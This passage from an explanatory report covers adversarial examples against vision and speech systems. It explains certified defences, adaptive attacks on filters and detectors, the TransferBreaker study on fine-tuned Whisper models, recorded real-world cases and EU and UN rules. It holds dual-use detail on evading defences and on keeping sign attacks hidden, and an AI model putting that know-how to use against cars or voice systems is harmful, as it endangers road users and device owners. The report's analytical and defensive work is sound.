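These cases suggest that the most important thing to check in any claim about a defence is whether the testers designed an attack for that defence or only ran existing ones. Some results are also signs of hidden gradients. An attacker with full access can always reuse an example computed on another model, so if transferred examples work better than direct attacks, the direct attacks are too weak. The same applies if an attack that only makes queries works better than one that uses gradients. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so if a network still scores well at that budget, the test did not use a proper attack.

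### Randomised smoothing

A proof avoids the need to trust the tester's attack. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a guarantee. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

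(σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the top class, and p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of any other class. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r ÷ σ standard deviations. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the cloud moves straight out of the top class's region and into the rival's. The top class's probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r ÷ σ), while the rival's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r ÷ σ). The two probabilities are equal at the distance in the formula.

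With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. Suppose we also know that one particular target has a probability of at most 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the radius against that target is 0.25 × (1.28 + 2.33) = 0.90. The limits on the probabilities change with distance as follows:

| Size of perturbation (L2) | Top class, at least | Any other class, at most | Chosen target, at most |
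|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.64 | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 70% | 30% |

The guarantee has practical limits. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the program estimates them from thousands of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. Noise with σ = 0.5 is also very strong, equal to half the range from black to white, and makes the classifier less accurate. The radius is small too. A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about 3/255. Turning a single colour pixel from black to white takes a distance of √3, or about 1.7, so the guarantee does not cover a sticker.

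### Protection against any error and against a chosen one

Within a radius of 0.64, no perturbation can change the classifier's answer, so none can produce the target answer. Between 0.64 and 0.90, a perturbation still cannot produce the target answer, but it might produce another wrong one.

For any defence, if no perturbation within the budget can change a correct answer, none can produce a chosen wrong one. For example, if the leading CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy is 73.71%, no attack within 8/255 can make it give a chosen wrong label for more than 26.29% of the test images. A better non-targeted attack would lower the accuracy estimate and so raise that limit.

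A model that resists attacks aimed at one wrong answer may still make other errors. In white-box tests by Zini and colleagues, Phi-3.5-Vision gave the description the attackers wanted for only 2% of pictures, but gave a wrong description for 93%. Resisting every possible target would rule out all errors, but testers usually try only a few.

A guarantee also applies only to particular inputs. Proving that a detector will keep reporting a stop sign in certain photographs would rule out attacks that hide the sign in those photographs, but not attacks that make an object appear on an empty road, because those start from a different image. A car would need guarantees against both kinds of attack.

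### Defences for driving

Patches often look different from the rest of a scene, so software can search for them. *Adversarial Patch Detection and Mitigation by Detecting High Entropy Regions* (2023) describes a method that looks for areas where pixel values are unusually irregular. But an attacker who knows this can penalise irregularity when designing the patch. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple white-box attacks broke most existing defences that clean up an image before classifying it. They also trained classifiers with a guarantee against patches, but the guarantee covered only small patches on small images. A patch detector might also miss posters that resemble street art, such as those made with DiffSign.

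Adding other sensors to a car's cameras helps against some attacks. Lidar measures shape, so it should not detect a flat picture of a pedestrian as a person. It helps much less with road signs, because their meaning is printed on them. An attacker who knows that a car uses both cameras and lidar can attack both. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed 3D-printed objects whose shapes hid them from both sensors. When the attacker had full access to the models, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the software that open-source driving systems use to combine data from the two sensors.

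Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that stereo cameras are vulnerable to repeating patterns, and that adding lidar did not remove this weakness. The leading existing defences they tested were also ineffective. They propose a new defence based on the similarity scores that a stereo system uses to match points between its two images. An attacker who knew about this defence might look for a pattern whose matches are less obviously ambiguous.

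In simulated drives by Wang, Luo and colleagues, memory of earlier frames stopped the original stop-sign attacks but often failed against versions the team had redesigned to account for the whole car. Spatial memorisation and maps protect better against hidden signs than against false ones, so an attacker who knows about these defences can switch from hiding real signs to making false ones appear.

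### Filters and detectors for speech

A speech recogniser can try to remove a perturbation before it transcribes the recording. Nafez and colleagues tested two such filters on a medium-sized Whisper model that they had adapted to Portuguese. One was a standard noise remover. The other was diffusion purification, which adds noise to a recording and then uses a generative model to reconstruct the speech. The attacks were non-targeted, and the table gives the share of words the recogniser got wrong:

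| Protection | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| Noise remover | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion purification | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16.1% | 42.9% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.1% | 21.7% |

Both filters left more than half of the words wrong, and purification more than doubled the error rate on ordinary speech. The test was also easy for the filters, because the researchers had computed the attacks on the public version of Whisper without taking the filters into account. An attacker who expects a filter can include it in the search or make the perturbation louder. Carlini and Wagner's examples withstood MP3 compression this way.

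A system can instead try to detect an attack and reject the recording. One common method for speaker verification compares the speaker's similarity score before and after purification, since removing a perturbation should change the score sharply. According to Wang and colleagues, such detectors often rely on the attacker having computed the perturbation on the same model that the detector uses, and they do much worse on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues train their own detector only on genuine recordings, and it flags any recording that differs too much from them.

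On a collection of 628,000 recordings, this detector had an equal error rate of 11.2%. This means that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it misses 11.2% of attacks and rejects 11.2% of genuine speakers. If one in 1,000 calls to a telephone bank were an attack, the detector would reject about 126 genuine customers for every attack it caught.

Attackers can adapt to detectors too, by searching for a perturbation that fools both the model and the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner used this approach to defeat all ten image detectors they examined. A detector for adversarial audio needs the same kind of test before anyone can rely on it.

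### TransferBreaker

Many organisations take a public speech recogniser such as Whisper, train it further on their own recordings, and keep the resulting model private. Nafez and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this secrecy gives little protection. They computed non-targeted perturbations on the public models, limited to about 1/22 of the speech's average amplitude, and fed the altered recordings to the private versions. Across four models and three languages, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

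Some of the wrong transcripts looked so normal that someone reading only the transcript would have no reason to suspect an attack. For example, when a speaker said in Portuguese that a train had arrived ten minutes late, Whisper produced a subtitle credit and a message thanking the audience for watching.

Their defence, TransferBreaker, adapts adversarial training to this situation. During training, it chooses at random between two kinds of perturbation. It computes the first on the public model alone, as an ordinary attacker would. For the second, it starts with the public model's gradients and gradually gives more weight to the private model's, to find perturbations that work on both. It also penalises the private model if its internal representation of an altered recording differs from the public model's representation of the original. Training took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary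 adversarial training.

Against perturbations computed on the public models, TransferBreaker reduced the average word error rate to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. It also harmed recognition of unaltered speech slightly less, with an error rate of 18.9% compared with 20.3%.

The researchers then gave the attacker more information. An attacker who knows the method can use it to train a similar model and compute perturbations on that. The word error rates for models protected by TransferBreaker were:

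| What the attacker has | Whisper, Polish | Wav2Vec2, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | Wav2Vec2, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| The public model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| The public model and the defence method | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| The same, plus the private training data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Full access to the private model | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

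Knowing the method was enough for attackers to bring the error rate above 40% in every case. It also removed most of TransferBreaker's advantage over ordinary adversarial training. The advantage averaged 15 percentage points against attackers who knew only the public model, but fell to about two points (43.1% compared with 45.0%) against those who knew the method. Against attackers with full access, the two defences were practically equal. TransferBreaker is therefore most useful against people who attack the public model and don't know how a company has protected its own version.

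Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted attacks or play the recordings aloud. They do not claim to guarantee protection against non-targeted attacks, so an attacker may still be able to make a system transcribe some recordings as a sentence of the attacker's choice.

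## Attacks recorded outside research, and what the rules require

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly known case of someone using an adversarial example to attack a car or a voice assistant outside research. Criminals have used adversarial examples against at least one other kind of commercial AI system, and people have disrupted robotaxis and smart speakers in simpler ways. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because people could easily mistake an attack on a road sign for an ordinary software failure. The rules now in force would do little to reveal such an attack.

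### Altered logos and a borrowed face

The clearest recorded attack involves phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, dates the case to December 2022. Researchers at the security company Norton found adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The detector combined several image classifiers, one of which checked whether a page looked like a known brand. The attackers had fooled that classifier by altering the brands' logos by hand, but other parts of the system still flagged the sites.

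This was in effect a non-targeted attack, since it didn't matter what the classifier took the logo for, as long as it missed the brand. The case may also make the detector look better than it was, because researchers would be less likely to find a site that fooled every component and raised no alarm.

MITRE labels each case an "incident" if it involved a real attacker, or an "exercise" if researchers were testing a system. Of eleven consecutive cases, seven are exercises and four are incidents. Only one of those incidents, the phishing case, involves adversarial examples, and none of the eleven cases concerns a vehicle or a speech recogniser.

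Databases also use the term loosely. From 2018, two people in China got past the facial recognition of Shanghai's tax office and collected $77 million through fake invoices. They bought photographs of real people, animated them so that the faces blinked, and fed the video to the system through a virtual camera. The software recognised the faces correctly but did not detect that the video was fake. The pair's goal was targeted, because they had to pass as particular people, but they did not compute any perturbation to reach it. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, still files the case under "Adversarial Example", and MITRE calls it an adversarial attack.

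### Why silence is weak evidence

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of harm involving AI, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A little-known attack on a car could be recorded there under another name or missing altogether. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that few incident databases cover AI security, and that most rely on media articles instead of reports from the organisations involved. An attack therefore usually enters the record only if someone recognises it and a journalist writes about it.

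An attack would be hard to recognise. After a crash, an investigator might establish that the car failed to stop at a sign. To identify an attack, they would also have to suspect a sticker that looks like graffiti and test it on the software version the car was running. The attacker might have removed the sticker by then. Someone whose smart speaker opened the door during a song would have just as little reason to suspect the song. Manufacturers may also not treat such a flaw as a security problem. Tesla, for example, responded to the Tencent lane test by saying that drivers could always override the system.

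How much the silence tells us depends on the chance that an attack becomes public:

| Chance that each attack becomes public | Chance of hearing nothing after 5 attacks | After 50 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 61% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3% | almost zero |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A few attacks could have gone unnoticed in the first two rows, but someone would probably have noticed a large campaign unless attacks are extremely hard to recognise.

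### A car wrapped in a pattern

The closest case on a road involved a surveillance camera. Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that read licence plates and can identify a vehicle by features such as its make, colour and damage. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris covered in an AI-generated pattern past one of these cameras at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. This was a single test of a hiding attack. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports his claim that the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as a car.

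Swearingen had prepared it by transfer. According to Fast Company (2026), he ran 31.7 million digital tests to find patterns that confuse several vision models at once. He also sells clothing with such patterns and says the patterns can confuse 11 models.

A fuller test gave weaker results, and again showed that millions of digital successes had overstated how well a pattern would work against a real camera. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (September 2026) reports that the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera would not save a photo if its confidence was below 75%. When the team wrapped only the body, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also wrapped the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

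The case also differs from an attack on a driving system because the owner altered his own car to avoid being tracked, and the camera's mistake put nobody in danger. The change was not slight, although people could still see that the Yaris was a car. A clear licence-plate sticker shown by the journalist Benn Jordan fits the definition of an adversarial example better because, according to Carscoops, it leaves the plate readable to people but confuses the software. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that drivers also try simpler methods, such as plate covers.

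### Cones and broadcasts

In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and a man in Denver has been trapping Waymo's cars with cones. An appearing attack might aim for the same result, a car that stops without good reason. But the cones were real objects that any passer-by could see, and the cars correctly treated them as obstacles.

Television broadcasts have triggered viewers' voice assistants both by accident and on purpose. In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego repeated a child's request to Amazon's Alexa for a doll's house, and viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order one. In April 2017, Burger King deliberately triggered Google's assistant with an advertisement in which an actor asked it about the company's hamburger, and viewers' speakers read out a description. Within hours, Google stopped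 its devices from responding to the advertisement.

The assistants transcribed both broadcasts correctly, so neither was an adversarial example. But the broadcasts show that one recording can reach many homes at once, and that a manufacturer can react quickly when everyone can hear the command. A command hidden in music might take longer to trace.

### Do attackers have easier means?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply remove or cover it. This requires no knowledge of the car's software and also works on human drivers. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022), the paper on which MITRE's phishing case is based, makes a related point about attacks in practice. The phishers got past the brand classifier just by editing logos by hand.

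Tests on products support this argument. When Wang and colleagues tried published hiding attacks on production cars, the attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time, whereas removing a sign always prevents a camera from detecting it. Plain spoken commands also worked more reliably on voice assistants than Chen and colleagues' disguised ones. An attacker would choose the harder method only if it had some other advantage.

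An adversarial pattern may have the advantage of scale, because it can affect every car that runs the same software. Scale matters more if an attacker can publish a design for others to print, or broadcast a sound to thousands of devices. At any one junction, it is a poor reason to prefer a sticker to removing the sign, because a missing sign affects cars of every make. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight found a single string that attackers could add to malicious files to get them past the antivirus software Cylance. A shared weakness like this makes an attack easy to repeat, although the manufacturer may also be able to fix it everywhere with one update.

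Stealth is a better reason to use stickers instead of removing the sign. Drivers would notice a missing stop sign and the road authority would replace it, whereas a few stickers might stay up for months. Suppose 10,000 cars pass a junction each day, and one in 50 is running vulnerable software. If the authority replaces a missing sign after two days, 20,000 cars will have passed without it. If stickers stay up for 60 days, 12,000 vulnerable cars will have passed them. On these invented figures, the extra time largely offsets the smaller share of cars affected, but only if the stickers work every time. At a success rate of 6.67%, they would affect about 800 cars.

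The balance is different for appearing attacks because they could target specific companies' cars. A real stop sign put up in the wrong place will also stop human drivers, who may report it. A poster that only a machine takes for a stop sign could make one company's cars brake while other traffic continues. Removing a sign does not offer this selectivity, which might appeal to someone who wants to damage a particular manufacturer.

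If a car with driver assistance runs a stop sign, people are likely to suspect the driver or the software before they suspect that someone put a sticker on the sign. That would suit a saboteur, but not an extortionist or a terrorist, who needs people to know that an attack took place. Most criminals also want money, and making a car misread a road sign doesn't earn them any. The easier alternatives are therefore a good explanation for why these attacks aren't common, but they don't rule out a patient attacker who wants to harm one company or person without being noticed.

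### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs. The systems' security measures must address, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). This wording covers both targeted and non-targeted attacks.

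The article does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as some biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. After those dates, a manufacturer can still sell a type of system that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly.

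The Act also does not define how much resilience is enough. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, and it leaves measurement methods to be developed. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with the terms used in machine-learning research. Technical standards are meant to fill in the details, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated), they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, by October 2026.

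The Act's reach is even narrower for cars, which fall under Section B of Annex I, a list of products that have their own safety laws. Under the amended text, only a few articles of the Act apply to these products, and Article 15 is not one of them. The European Union says the separate laws will include matching requirements "in due course". Until then, the amendment lets member states permit real-world tests of AI systems in these products against the standards of Articles 8 to 15, but it does not require carmakers to run them.

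The Act's duty to report serious incidents (Article 73) does not apply directly to cars either. Even if it did, it would reveal only some attacks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death or serious damage to property. A sticker that made a car miss a sign without causing a crash would not count. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* predicted that mandatory reporting under the Act would improve incident databases, but for attacks on cars that improvement will have to come from other laws.

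Most home voice assistants are not high-risk systems, so Article 15 won't cover them. They fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, which was due to require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026. A command hidden in a song might qualify, but the manufacturer would first have to discover it, and would then report it to the authorities, not the public.

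### Rules and standards for vehicles

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on car cybersecurity. It has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024, but the US has not adopted it. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess the risks of cyberattack, test their protections before a model is approved, and monitor vehicles on the road for attacks. They must report the monitoring results at least once a year to the authority that approved the vehicle.

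As written, these duties are broad enough to include adversarial examples, but the regulation doesn't name them or prescribe a test for them. Monitoring may also miss them, because a sticker on a sign reaches the car as an ordinary camera image, without the suspicious messages that an intruder in the car's network can leave behind. Even if a manufacturer identified such an attack, the regulation would not require it to tell the public.

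In 2021, the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The reports can show that a car ran a stop sign, but an attack that caused no crash would not appear in them. If an attack did cause a crash, the company would still have to work out that someone had altered the sign.

Separate voluntary standards cover the cybersecurity of vehicles (ISO/SAE 21434) and the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO 21448). ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a camera misreads a dirty sign. It leaves deliberate attacks to the security standards. An adversarial sticker belongs to both fields, since an attacker exploits a weakness in perception without breaking into the vehicle's systems. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated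 Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) discusses adversarial examples in relation to both. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800 from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including errors in a model's output.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary. It gives companies and regulators shared names for attacks but requires no tests or incident reports. A more useful rule would make manufacturers test the whole car against attacks that hide real objects and, separately, against attacks that make it detect objects that aren't there. It would also make them keep the camera images from before a crash, so that investigators could run the images through the same software and check whether an altered sign had caused the error.
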